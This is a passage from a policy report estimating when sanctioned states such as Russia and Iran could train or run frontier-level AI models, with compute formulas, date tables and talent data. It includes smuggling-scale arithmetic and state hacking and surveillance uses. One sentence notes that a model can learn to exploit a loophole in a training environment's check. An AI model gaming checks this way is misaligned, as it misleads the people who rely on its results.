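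Outside evidence is limited. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra ranks 22nd on MERA, a set of Russian-language tests, with an overall score of 0.712, but the GigaChat team ran the model itself, on 32 H100s, and submitted the result (MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026)). Professors at Skoltech, a Russian university, tested GigaChat on 500 computer science questions, including some on cybersecurity, and it answered 76.9% correctly (Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026)). The professors wrote new questions, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Measuring how far GigaChat lags foreign models would require giving them the same exam.

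Sberbank publishes GigaChat's weights, so anyone with enough chips can test the model properly, but few people seem to have tried. Version 3.1 had 195 downloads in a month on Hugging Face, and version 3.5 had 1,308.

Russian companies increasingly use foreign models instead. Kommersant reports that use of foreign models by customers of the main Russian cloud platforms grew several-fold in 2026, and that most of the demand had shifted to Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. More Russian companies are also adapting open models to their own needs, according to an industry expert quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders*.

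The AI law that Putin signed in July 2026 creates a category of "national" models, which may include foreign components with open licences as long as a Russian developer controls them. A stricter category, "sovereign" models, requires a Russian developer to be able to reproduce the whole model. So an official announcement of a new national model would not prove that Russia had trained it from scratch.

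### Iran and North Korea

Iran is banned from buying American chips, and it may also lack companies that could do what Sberbank does. According to Kiselev, Iran had a technology boom in the 2010s, when sanctions kept foreign competitors out and local versions of Amazon and Uber appeared. Members of the elite then seized the successful businesses, and many entrepreneurs gave up. That makes a commercial AI developer less likely, but it would not prevent the government from building a cluster for its own use.

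A small cluster would be fairly easy to smuggle. AI servers often hold eight chips each, so 1,000 A100s fit in 125 servers and 5,000 in 625. In a hundred days, 1,000 A100s would deliver about 9e23 FLOP, roughly what Microsoft used for Phi-4, which matched GPT-4 in late 2024. Five thousand would deliver 4.5e24 FLOP, more than Sberbank used for GigaChat Ultra. The Iranian dates below assume clusters of these sizes, which are not estimates of what Iran owns.

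North Korea is probably in an even weaker position. A 2017 UN Security Council resolution bans selling it machinery and electrical equipment, which includes AI servers. North Korea has long experience of evading sanctions, and it would need to smuggle in only 13 servers to get a hundred A100s. But in a hundred days they would deliver only 9e22 FLOP, about 3% of the compute used to train GigaChat Ultra, so North Korean hackers would get much more from a downloaded model than from one trained on those chips.

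### From chips to dates

The waiting rule given earlier also works with compute in place of money, and it can allow for growth in the state's own compute. Suppose that a leading developer trained a model with C_X FLOP and that the state's largest possible run is C_S. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g a year and the state's compute grows by a factor of h, the gap between them shrinks by a factor of g × h each year:

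arrival = original release + log(C_X ÷ C_S) ÷ log(g × h)

If the state's compute stays the same, h is 1. If its chips break down faster than it can replace them, h is below 1.

Grok 4 is a useful example because its estimated training compute is among the highest of any 2025 model. A run of 3e24 FLOP, like GigaChat Ultra's, uses 1/167 of that compute. If a state can manage only a run of that size and the compute needed to match Grok 4 falls threefold a year, the state must wait log(167) ÷ log(3), or 4.7 years, until early 2030. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the wait is 2.9 years, until mid-2028. For a state that can manage a run of 3e25 FLOP, the gap is a factor of 17 and the dates are early 2028 and early 2027, respectively.

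The table applies the formula to a range of assumptions, again with h set to 1. The dates are this report's own calculations, not published forecasts. Each run lasts a hundred days at 35% utilisation, except Russia's smallest, which is the estimate for GigaChat Ultra.

| State and assumed chips | Largest run | Threefold fall a year | Sixfold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, a run like GigaChat Ultra's | 3e24 FLOP | early 2030 | mid-2028 | late 2027 |
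| Russia, all 18,000 A100-equivalents in T1's count | 1.6e25 FLOP | mid-2028 | mid-2027 | early 2027 |
| Russia, 10,000 H100s | 3e25 FLOP | early 2028 | early 2027 | late 2026 |
| Iran, 300 A100s | 2.7e23 FLOP | mid-2032 | late 2029 | late 2028 |
| Iran, 1,000 A100s | 9e23 FLOP | early 2031 | early 2029 | early 2028 |
| Iran, 5,000 A100s | 4.5e24 FLOP | late 2029 | early 2028 | mid-2027 |

These are dates by which the compute would be enough to begin a training run, so the model would follow at least three months later. The earliest Russian date also requires a cluster that Russia isn't known to have.

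A government could get 3.65 times as much compute by training for a year instead of a hundred days. If compute requirements fell threefold a year, it could start 14 months earlier, but the run would take almost nine months longer, so the model would arrive only about five months sooner. If they fell sixfold a year, the longer run would save no time, because waiting for better methods would be just as effective.

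### What would move the dates

If Russia's chip supply grows steadily, the dates would be earlier. T1 expects Russian spending on AI chips to rise from 52 billion roubles in 2024 to 258 billion in 2030, about 1.3-fold a year. If each rouble also bought 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before, Russia's purchases of compute would grow 1.8-fold a year. Its largest training run might grow at the same rate, which would move the early-2030 date to mid-2028.

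The fall in parallel imports in late 2026 makes such growth doubtful. If breakdowns and failed deliveries reduced Russia's usable compute by 20% a year, the same date would move to mid-2031. Chinese chips could change the date more than anything Russia makes itself. Ten thousand of them would bring it forward by about two years if they matched H100s in training.

If distillation also cuts the compute needed fourfold, the dates move about 15 months earlier with requirements falling threefold a year, and nine months earlier with requirements falling sixfold a year.

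The choice of frontier model matters just as much. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, is only 6.6e25 FLOP. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, Russia would have enough compute to match GPT-5 with a 3e24 FLOP run in mid-2028, nearly two years before it could match Grok 4. OpenAI and xAI had similar ambitions but used very different amounts of compute, so C_X is better understood as what one developer happened to use than as the minimum a capability required.

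Sberbank's record suggests adding some delay to these dates for know-how. Its GigaChat 3.1 Ultra averages 66.6% and DeepSeek's V3-0324 averages 64.8% on the 11 tests for which the GigaChat team reports both models' scores. DeepSeek's model came out in March 2025, a year before Sberbank's, and both took about 3e24 FLOP to train. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, Sberbank could have done as well with a third of the compute by using the best methods of March 2026. It apparently gained very little from a year of progress elsewhere.

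Sberbank's circumstances may partly explain this. It had never trained such a large model, it must have settled the design many months before the release, and it wanted a model that was good at Russian. But a test on GPT-4 gives a similar result. Assuming a run of 3e24 FLOP and a threefold annual fall in the compute required, the formula predicts that Russia would match GPT-4 at the end of 2024. Sberbank released the preview of its first model of that scale 11 months later, although an earlier GigaChat may have reached GPT-4's level before then. It therefore seems reasonable to add about a year to the Russian dates. Iran would probably need a larger correction, since it has no comparable record of training large models.

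### Comparing the dates with the claimed lags

The dates are much later than Frolov's claim implies. If Russian models were only 12 months behind the best American ones in October 2026, they would already have passed Grok 4, which came out 15 months earlier. Sberbank could have matched Grok 4 in that time with a run of 3e24 FLOP only if the compute requirement had fallen 60-fold a year. That rate equals MIRI's highest estimate, which is not credible for broad ability over several years.

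Sberbank may have used more compute to train GigaChat 3.5 Ultra than GigaChat Ultra, but it hasn't published enough to estimate how much. If it used 3e25 FLOP, a 9.5-fold yearly fall in compute requirements would be enough. Sberbank may also have trained the model on foreign models' outputs. Or Frolov may have been thinking of everyday tasks in Russian, where it is hard to tell a good 2026 model from a better one. This last explanation fits the test results best, because GigaChat 3.5 Ultra is far behind DeepSeek on Terminal-Bench 2.

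Scharre's estimate is closer to the dates in the table. He concluded that a buyer limited to old chips could match the leaders two to three years later. The table puts Russia 1.6 to 4.7 years behind Grok 4 if the compute needed falls three- to sixfold a year. The longer delays arise mainly because Scharre assumed his buyer could get as many old chips as it could afford, while Russia is limited by how many it can obtain.

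We can't calculate when Russia or Iran could train a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, because the formula needs a value for C_X and there are no reliable training-compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. Assuming, as a guess, that Mythos Preview took ten times as much compute as Grok 4, Russia could match it with a run of 3e24 FLOP in mid-2030 if compute requirements fall sixfold a year, or around the start of 2033 if they fall threefold. However, any state has been able to download GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, since August 2026.

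## Whether mid-tier states can run capable models at scale

Any state can download GLM-5.3 instead of training its own model, but a shortage of chips can still limit how many copies it runs, and therefore what it can do with the model. One or two servers are enough for a handful of hacking agents. A chatbot for a whole population, or a research programme that uses thousands of agents, could require more AI chips than Russia is known to have.

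### The compute for each token

A finished model only makes predictions and has no errors to correct, so each active parameter takes 2 FLOP per token instead of the 6 it takes in training:

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

A model with 40 billion active parameters, slightly more than GigaChat Ultra, needs 8e10 FLOP for each token it reads or writes. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has a peak speed of 1e18 FLOP a second. At 10% utilisation, the cluster would process 1.25 million tokens a second, or 108 billion a day.

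AISI allows an agent up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated attack on a company's network. The cluster could run about 1,080 attempts of that length a day. At $2 an hour per chip, each would cost about $44. AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 is $46 at list prices, so the example's assumptions are at least plausible.

A state that uses its chips to run models can't use them for training at the same time. Training GigaChat Ultra would take the same 1,000 H100s about a hundred days, and in that time they could instead make 108,000 attempts at AISI's simulated attack. The leading companies face this choice too. Lennart Heim, interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, says that, according to recent reports, roughly 60% of their compute goes into research and development and the rest into serving customers.

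### Memory

The example assumes 10% utilisation, well below the 30–50% typical of large training runs, because a chip can do arithmetic much faster than its memory can supply the numbers. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token it generates, because each token depends on the one before.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip and uses all its parameters for every token:

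time per token = the larger of (bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × requests ÷ chip speed)

The first term is the time the chip spends reading parameters, and the second is the time it spends on arithmetic. One reading serves every request the chip is handling, so extra requests cost nothing until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. That happens when:

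requests = bytes per parameter × chip speed ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes a second from memory. At 2 bytes per parameter, it needs about 300 simultaneous requests to keep its arithmetic units busy, and a single request uses only 0.3% of their capacity. A state running a few secret operations won't have that many requests to combine, so it pays far more per token than a company with millions of customers, although its total bill may still be small.

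The model also has to fit in memory, along with the text it is working on. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which leaves 140 to store intermediate results from its conversations. Storing these results saves the server from reprocessing the whole text for every new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts them at 280 megabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens. The server therefore has room for 500 conversations of that length, but only about 30 conversations of 128,000 tokens, a length that agents can reach.

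Long inputs also slow down the world's largest clusters. Epoch AI estimates that all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, successors to the H100, could together generate 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, the rate would fall to 500 million, one-fortieth as many. If the model has 30 to 40 billion active parameters, these figures imply roughly 30% utilisation for the short requests and 10% for the long ones, including the work of processing the input. So 10% utilisation is a reasonable assumption for agents, which often handle long inputs, on modern, well-run machines, but it may be optimistic for smuggled servers.

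### What would change the estimate

Generating answers faster for each user reduces the cluster's total output. On Erdil's figures, a provider that runs DeepSeek-V3 at 116 tokens a second for each user gets about 500 tokens a second from each H100, which is less than 4% utilisation. A thousand chips would then generate half a million tokens a second instead of processing 1.25 million. The cluster would complete a quarter as many tasks if the model had four times as many active parameters, or if three-quarters of the chips were idle or broken.

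Older chips also complete fewer tasks. A thousand A100s at 10% utilisation would manage about 320 a day. But each task need not take much longer, since Erdil estimates that the model Llama 3 70B can write up to 132 tokens a second on A100s and 152 on H100s. Even on the much older V100 it can reach 105, though that takes 102 chips instead of 24. A state with old chips can therefore run agents at close to full speed, but fewer at once.

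The real number of tasks could also be much higher than 1,080, because the example assumes that the cluster processes every token from scratch. AISI's price for a 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4 Pro is $1.19. For a model with 40 billion active parameters, processing that many tokens from scratch would take an H100 over an hour and cost $2.22, even if it ran nonstop in its faster 8-bit mode. Most of the 100 million tokens are probably text the model has already processed, for which the server has kept its intermediate results, although DeepSeek may instead be selling at a loss.

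### Why agents use so many tokens

A chatbot can often answer a question in a few hundred tokens, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps first. An agent repeatedly runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, and it usually sends the model the whole history again at each step. If an agent takes 1,000 steps, with an average history of 100,000 tokens and 500 tokens written per step, the model reads 100 million tokens and writes 500,000.

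*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that programming agents used far more tokens than models that discussed code with a user or solved a problem in one go, mostly because the agents had much more input to process. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) concludes that specifying a task carefully can substantially reduce token use, at least for some tasks.

Cutting an agent's tokens too far makes it less capable. In one of AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from a larger budget than older ones did. AISI usually limits these tasks to 2.5 million tokens to compare models, and it warns that this understates what they can do. A state with few chips may therefore get worse results than a leading developer from the same model, unless it concentrates its chips on a few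 tasks.

### Small and large appetites

A search for security flaws can use very little compute. CyberScoop describes an experiment in which Anthropic's agents looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21, and a coordinated group found 266. The two searches took 6.5 million and 27 million tokens. On the assumptions above, one server with eight H100s could process 27 million tokens in 45 minutes, and renting it for a whole day would cost less than $400. (Anthropic's models may be larger than the one in the example, which would raise the cost.)

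More chips would not make a single agent much faster either. Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3 reaches its top speed for one user, 215 tokens a second, on 14 H100s. Beyond that, the chips lose more time communicating than they save by sharing the work. So a government that wants to break into one ministry's network can run its agent about as fast as a rich company could run the same model.

Uses that involve a whole population or thousands of agents need much more compute. The table shows how many H100s various uses would need at 1,250 tokens a second per chip. The figures for surveillance and the chatbot are illustrative.

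| Use | Tokens a second | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attacks a day, 100 million tokens each | 12,000 | 9 |
| Surveillance of 80 million people, 5,000 tokens a day each | 4.6 million | 3,700 |
| A chatbot for 30 million people, 20,000 tokens a day each | 6.9 million | 5,600 |
| Internal use at Meta | 23 million | 19,000 |
| Anthropic's agents on one internal platform | 10–48 million | 7,800–39,000 |

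T1 counted 18,000 A100-equivalents of AI chips in Russia, which equals about 5,400 H100s. The whole stock would fall slightly short of what the chatbot needs, and a real service would also need spare capacity for the times of day when most people use it. Heim points out that ten times as many people using AI ten times as heavily would need close to 100 times the compute.

Surveillance could take much less compute than the table implies, because a police force doesn't need a leading model to read every message. A model with 4 billion active parameters could screen the messages on 370 H100s and pass the suspicious ones to a better model. Iran could plausibly smuggle in that many chips, but it would have to rent compute from China to run a high-quality national chatbot.

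Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If Meta's models were as large as the one in the example, its staff alone would need more than three times the AI chips in T1's count.

Automated research takes even more computing power. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform in August 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's monitors checked more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month, or about 370 a second. The lower estimate in the table assumes that each decision takes 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and the higher one assumes 128,000 tokens of input. Reusing stored results would reduce both estimates, but Anthropic's models may have more than 40 billion active parameters, which would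 raise them.

A single research project is much cheaper. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a project in which nine agents worked on an AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. A hundred such projects would cost about $1.8 million, which a state could easily afford.

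Giving every researcher this kind of help costs more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its median researcher uses over $600 of inference a day at list prices, and that the heaviest tenth of users each use over $7,000. A staff of 1,000 with the same usage would need at least $940,000 a day, or about $235 million over 250 working days. That is almost all of a $250 million government AI budget, though running the models on the government's own chips might cost less than list prices. OpenAI adds that compute may limit research more as other obstacles are removed.

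### Russia's shortage

There is little direct evidence of how much the chip shortage limits Russian companies' use of models. In its report on Gref's September speech, Kommersant says that every request to a finished model takes computing resources, so a lack of capacity holds back the use of larger models as well as their development. This is the newspaper's own explanation, and it gives no figures. Gref was talking about development. According to the Russian technology site Computerra, he thinks Chinese companies progress faster because they can run many experiments in parallel.

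T1 found that only 9% of Russian organisations have all the computing power they need for AI, which also suggests a shortage, but the figure doesn't separate training from use. Customers of Russian cloud platforms did increase their use of foreign models several-fold in 2026, so those platforms still had some room to grow. The evidence points to a shortage that makes large services expensive and slow to expand, but it doesn't suggest that Russia's intelligence services lack the few dozen chips a hacking team would need.

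### Whether inference is the binding limit

The argument that inference limits states more than training does comes mostly from writers on China. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that American export controls concentrate on training and overlook how much now depends on running models. Reasoning models and agents need inference compute, and automated research uses it to make further progress, so a small initial advantage in inference capacity could grow into a decisive one.

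*The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes a similar case against selling China the H20, an Nvidia chip designed for running models. Three Chinese companies had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion. IFP calculates that these orders would more than double China's stock of the chips and greatly improve its ability to offer models to many users. The worry makes sense because generating tokens depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so a chip that is too slow to train large models efficiently can still be good at running them.

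ChinaTalk argues that the shift towards inference strengthens China because it has steady access to suitable chips and runs models very efficiently. But *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the American think tank CSIS, describes "stubborn compute bottlenecks" in inference there even after DeepSeek's success.

The argument fits Russia and Iran better than China. They can download Chinese models and much of the software for running them efficiently, but they lack China's supply of chips. If open-weight models stay within a few months of the frontier, training will rarely limit these states, and the number of copies they can run will matter more. In Russia, a shortage of chips would limit civilian services, surveillance and research long before it limited targeted hacking. Inference capacity therefore limits only uses that need many agents or many users, and export controls that restrict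 it barely affect some of the most dangerous uses.

### Falling prices

Even for large-scale uses, a shortage of chips may not last, because the price of running a model of a given ability falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* found a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. A rough check using Erdil's cost estimates gives a similar rate. GPT-4 costs $4.53 per million tokens and Llama 3 70B costs $0.51, if both use 2 bytes per parameter and run on the same H100s at the same price. Llama 3 70B, released 13 months after the original GPT-4, matched GPT-4's June 2023 version on Epoch AI's index, so the price fell 9-fold over that period, or about 7.5-fold a year. However, the GPT-4 figure relies on an unofficial description of the model, and Llama 3 70B's test scores may overstate its ability.

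Prices per token can give a different answer from prices per task, because a cheaper model may need more tokens to finish the same work. AISI's comparison of two open-weight models with the older closed models they roughly match in cyber shows the difference:

| Models compared | Price of 100 million tokens | Price per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
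| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per token, but only 45 times cheaper on tasks that both models reliably solved. GLM-5.2 was 1.8 times cheaper per token and 2.5 times cheaper per task. These are advertised prices, which depend on each company's profit margin as well as its costs, and two comparisons are too few to establish a trend. They do suggest that falling token prices make completed tasks cheaper, though the saving varies widely.

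For a state, the price per completed task is the better guide. It may fall slowly, or even rise, if the state always uses the newest model and runs it for longer on each task. Studies that hold ability fixed and studies that follow the best available models can therefore both be right even when they reach opposite conclusions about whether AI is getting cheaper.

A state that can't buy new chips gets only the part of the fall that comes from better models and software. If better chips account for a factor of 1.4 in a 5- to 10-fold annual fall, models and software account for a factor of 3.6 to 7. The cluster that manages about 1,000 agent tasks a day now could manage 3,600 to 7,000 equally difficult ones a year later with the same hardware. At the slower rate, it would take about a year and a half for the chips in T1's count to be able to support as much agent activity as Anthropic had in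 August 2026, even on the higher estimate in the table. These agents would be only as capable as today's open-weight models, and Russia would have to give up every other use of the chips.

Epoch AI estimates that token use grows about tenfold a year while the world's capacity to run a given model grows only 3.4-fold, though it calls these estimates highly uncertain. If these trends continue, it expects the best models to become more expensive to use and ordinary users to move to smaller ones. Buyers under sanctions would face the shortage early, because their suppliers could legally sell the same chips to someone else.

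## What talent, data and engineering skill add to the requirement

Besides chips, a developer needs good data, engineers who can keep a large cluster running and researchers who know which experiments are worth doing. Sberbank gained little from a year of better methods when it trained GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, and a shortage of chips doesn't explain why. Forecasts based on chips alone will therefore tend to give dates that are too early.

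### The work behind a training run

In a large training run, thousands of chips each do part of the same calculation and constantly exchange results. If one fails, the others usually have to stop while engineers restart the run from the last saved copy. If each chip breaks down once every five years on average, a cluster of 5,000 chips has a failure about every nine hours. Training can also become unstable even when the hardware works. Meta published a logbook of such problems for OPT-175B, a language model it released in 2022. According to The Next Web's *Don’t expect large language models like the next GPT to be democratized*, Meta said the log showed how much human work they cause at scale.

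Poor engineering has the same effect as owning fewer chips. The cluster of 5,000 A100s used in earlier examples delivers 4.5e24 FLOP in a hundred days at 35% utilisation, but only 1.9e24 at 15%. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the less skilled operator reaches that capability about nine months later.

Skill can also reduce the number of operations a model needs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million and was no better. Dividing each model's training compute by its chip-hours gives roughly 3.3e14 FLOP a second per chip for both. DeepSeek therefore saved chip-hours mainly by designing a model that needed less than a tenth of the operations. Matching Meta's speed per chip also took skill, because DeepSeek's H800 chips had slower connections between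 them.

Russian data centre operators also face drone attacks. Ukrainian drones hit several Russian data centres in autumn 2026, including three belonging to Yandex and one that Sberbank was developing, according to a November 2026 New York Times report relayed by UNIAN. The government now plans to build data centres in remote coal-mining regions.

Collecting raw text is comparatively cheap, but developers then have to remove duplicates, low-quality text and copies of test questions. Most training data is public, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Data that experts have labelled or annotated is expensive, and companies usually keep it to themselves.

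Reinforcement learning, the training by trial and error behind GLM-5.3's hacking skills, needs practice environments. For hacking, an environment might consist of a simulated network, a goal and a program that checks whether the model reached the goal. If the check has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of learning to hack. Building many such environments takes people who know hacking well, so a state with experienced hackers may have an advantage here over an ordinary software company.

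Researchers also have to decide which ideas to test. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and nobody can afford to try every idea at full scale.

Much of this knowledge is public. Meta and DeepSeek published detailed accounts of how they trained Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and anyone can download software for dividing a training run among thousands of chips. But leading developers keep their newest methods secret and rarely publish their failed experiments, so an outsider may have to repeat those experiments.

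### How other developers matched GPT-3

The best historical evidence on which of these inputs matters most comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities in late 2022, studied nine models, including GPT-3, to trace how the technology spread. DeepMind, a British company owned by Google's parent, had a better model after seven months. Meta took 23 months to publish OPT-175B, the first deliberate copy that Cottier considered successful.

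Cottier concluded that limited access to compute had held developers back most, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right expertise. He didn't consider data or knowledge of methods a significant bottleneck, because data cost much less than compute and most of the methods became public. DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers, but they were slower mainly because they had not realised how useful such a model would be.

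These are his central estimates for the original and Meta's copy:

| | GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

In both projects, total compute was about four times what the final run used. If a state did its experiments on the same cluster, they would take eight to ten months on top of a hundred-day final run. It could avoid most of that delay by experimenting while it waited for the compute requirement to fall, but only if it planned that far ahead.

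For an average project of this kind, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with a 90% interval from 3 to 81. Staff skill still matters, because skilled staff waste less compute and the comparison leaves out the cost of attracting them. Cottier estimated that with $2 million of compute, only the top three to seven AI companies could have copied GPT-3 by 2022. With $10 million, four people with two years of combined experience in training models with at least a billion parameters would have been enough. The best teams could thus do the job for a fifth of the money. If costs fall fourfold a year, a less experienced team can match that cost by waiting 14 months.

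Cottier later wrote that he would probably no longer count Meta's OPT-175B as a successful copy of GPT-3. In that case, copying GPT-3 took longer than 23 months, and expertise may have mattered more than he first thought, since Meta had plenty of money. Abecassis and colleagues think Meta has more recently struggled to reach the frontier partly because it has too few leading researchers, even though it has ample compute and data.

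Cottier was also 85% confident that no state laboratory, university or independent group had built a publicly known model of this kind on its own. Governments had taken part only alongside AI companies. He could have missed a secret project, but the public record suggests that a state would do better to sponsor an existing company, as Russia can with Sberbank, than to start from nothing.

### What researchers can discover with eight chips

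A state with good researchers and few chips might try to invent its own ways of saving compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much hardware that takes, using 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it adds up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and calculates the combined speed of the chips.

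About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, which fit in a single server. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used 4e19 FLOP for all its models. One H100 at 35% utilisation could do that in about 32 hours.

Nine of the 36 needed hardly any computation. Many of these are faster ways of reaching a mathematically identical result, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check them. Researchers may still need many chips for a short time. Work on ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory needs among chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

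Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow research on algorithms in rival states. Researchers with fewer chips could also run them longer, so a cap of eight H100s might block fewer innovations than he calculates.

However, he counted only the experiments that researchers reported. The total leaves out failed attempts, much of the later work needed to show that a method still helps in large models, post-training, and everything that closed companies have kept secret. Half of the innovations also may not deliver half of the savings. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the progress up to 2023 to the transformer and better rules for balancing parameter count against the amount of training text. The transformer passes Barnett's test easily, but finding the right balance requires training many models of different sizes.

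This kind of research also requires more and more compute. Among innovations that used a significant amount, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues until 2028, a typical one will need about 1e24 FLOP and hardware equal to 1,000 H100s. The hypothetical Iranian cluster of 1,000 A100s would need almost four months to perform that many operations. Russia's known stock equals about 5,400 H100s, so it could support only a few such projects at once, even if the chips' owners used them for nothing else.

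A poor but skilled state can therefore make discoveries of its own, and it can read about many more. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3. But one discovery doesn't save much time. If a talented team halves the compute needed for a model while the requirement is already falling threefold a year, the state gains less than eight months, and it still needs enough chips for the final training run.

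### Who has left Russia and Iran

Russia has a strong tradition in mathematics, but many of its specialists have gone abroad. PRO TV Chișinău's *Aproape 877.000 de cetățeni ruși locuiesc legal în UE* reports that a new wave of departures began in spring 2026 and included many young IT and engineering workers. The research project OutRush estimated that at most 8% of those who left after the 2022 invasion had returned by summer 2024. A telecoms analyst told the Russian news service NSN in May 2026 that internet blocks were driving IT workers abroad again, though in smaller numbers than in 2022.

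Pay is part of the reason. According to the Chinese site Huxiu, a top algorithms expert in Moscow might earn a few hundred thousand dollars a year, while Silicon Valley offers several times as much, plus shares. Huxiu gives no source for these figures.

Other evidence suggests that Russia is now keeping more of its graduates. The rector of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology said that about 10% of graduates used to continue at foreign universities, compared with about 5% now, according to Mail.ru. Western universities have made it harder for Russians to study there. Demand for skilled workers in Russia is also weak. Gazeta.ru reports that STEM vacancies fell by 34.5% in 2025, and vacancies at IT companies by 44%. A government project could recruit from this pool, but few people in it will have trained a large model.

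Iran's losses look more serious. Zimmt's *Una solución creativa para la "fuga de cerebros" en Irán* cites a survey centre's finding that about 67% of workers in Iran's high-tech industry were at some stage of emigrating in 2023. The government then cut the centre's budget and closed its offices. A year later, the science minister said a quarter of university professors had left. Iran Front Page's *Minister Of Science* reports that professors earned about $1,000 a month, and some young ones only $300, while neighbouring countries offered $4,000 to $7,000.

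The number of Iranian students in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, rose from about 40,000 in 2015 to more than 105,000 in 2024 (HeadTopics' *تحلیل آمار مهاجرت نخبگان از ایران بر اساس گزارش OECD*). Two wars since then have given educated Iranians more reasons to leave. *Iran's growing exodus of young talent* (von Hein) describes professionals who moved to Turkey after the American and Israeli air strikes of February 2026, hoping to continue to Europe.

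These figures cover whole professions, whereas OpenAI's core team for GPT-3 had 25 people. Paying that many researchers $350,000 each, the salary of a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic, would cost less than $9 million a year. Either government could afford it. Finding people with the right experience is harder, because researchers can get it only by working on large models. Sberbank and Yandex employ such people, but no Iranian company is known to.

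Anton Frolov of Sberbank blames Russia's lag on chips, but he told Vesti that following the leaders also helps, because Russian engineers can develop models with far fewer resources. That is plausible for methods the leaders publish, though GigaChat 3.1 Ultra showed little sign of such savings. Stepan Gershuni, a Russian technology investor quoted in the New York Times report, thinks limited access to talent and capital is holding Russia back, as well as limited compute.

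### The skill needed to adapt a downloaded model

A state that downloads a model needs fewer specialists, but it may still need some. In an interview before the St Petersburg economic forum in June 2026, Sberbank's first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, said that foreign partners could download GigaChat themselves. But according to Dnes.bg, he said they lacked the specialists to configure and train it to avoid content their governments considered undesirable. Sberbank wants to sell them this service, so he has a reason to emphasise the difficulty.

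How much skill a state needs depends on what it wants to do. Cottier estimated that one excellent computer science graduate could learn to run a GPT-3-sized model in three months. Producing as much text as 1% of all tweets for a year would take about ten software and machine-learning engineers. A small hacking team could probably run a published model unchanged with no more specialists than that. Retraining the model to follow a government's political line, or to regain hacking skills that its developer removed, is a larger project.

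### Origin and availability

In the Oxford memo, Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about talent outside the United States and China. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in other countries. The memo argues that a partnership of mid-sized economies could "call home" many of them.

The figure is a poor guide to how many would come. It includes anyone born elsewhere, even if they have spent their whole career in California. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was born in the Soviet Union, but that doesn't mean he would work for Sberbank. The list also covers only researchers who use the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. Researchers earn citations for influential papers, often old ones, so someone who keeps a large cluster running at a secretive company may have hardly any.

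The memo's plan relies on high salaries, powerful computers and a project that researchers would be proud to join. France or Canada might offer all of these if they pooled resources with others. Russia and Iran would be asking people to return to countries at war or under sanctions, often to the same conditions that made them leave. They could pressure relatives or forbid experts to travel, but these measures work better for keeping people than for attracting them.

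### Agents as substitute engineers

AI agents could make these shortages less important. A state would then need only chips, a published training recipe and an agent able to follow it.

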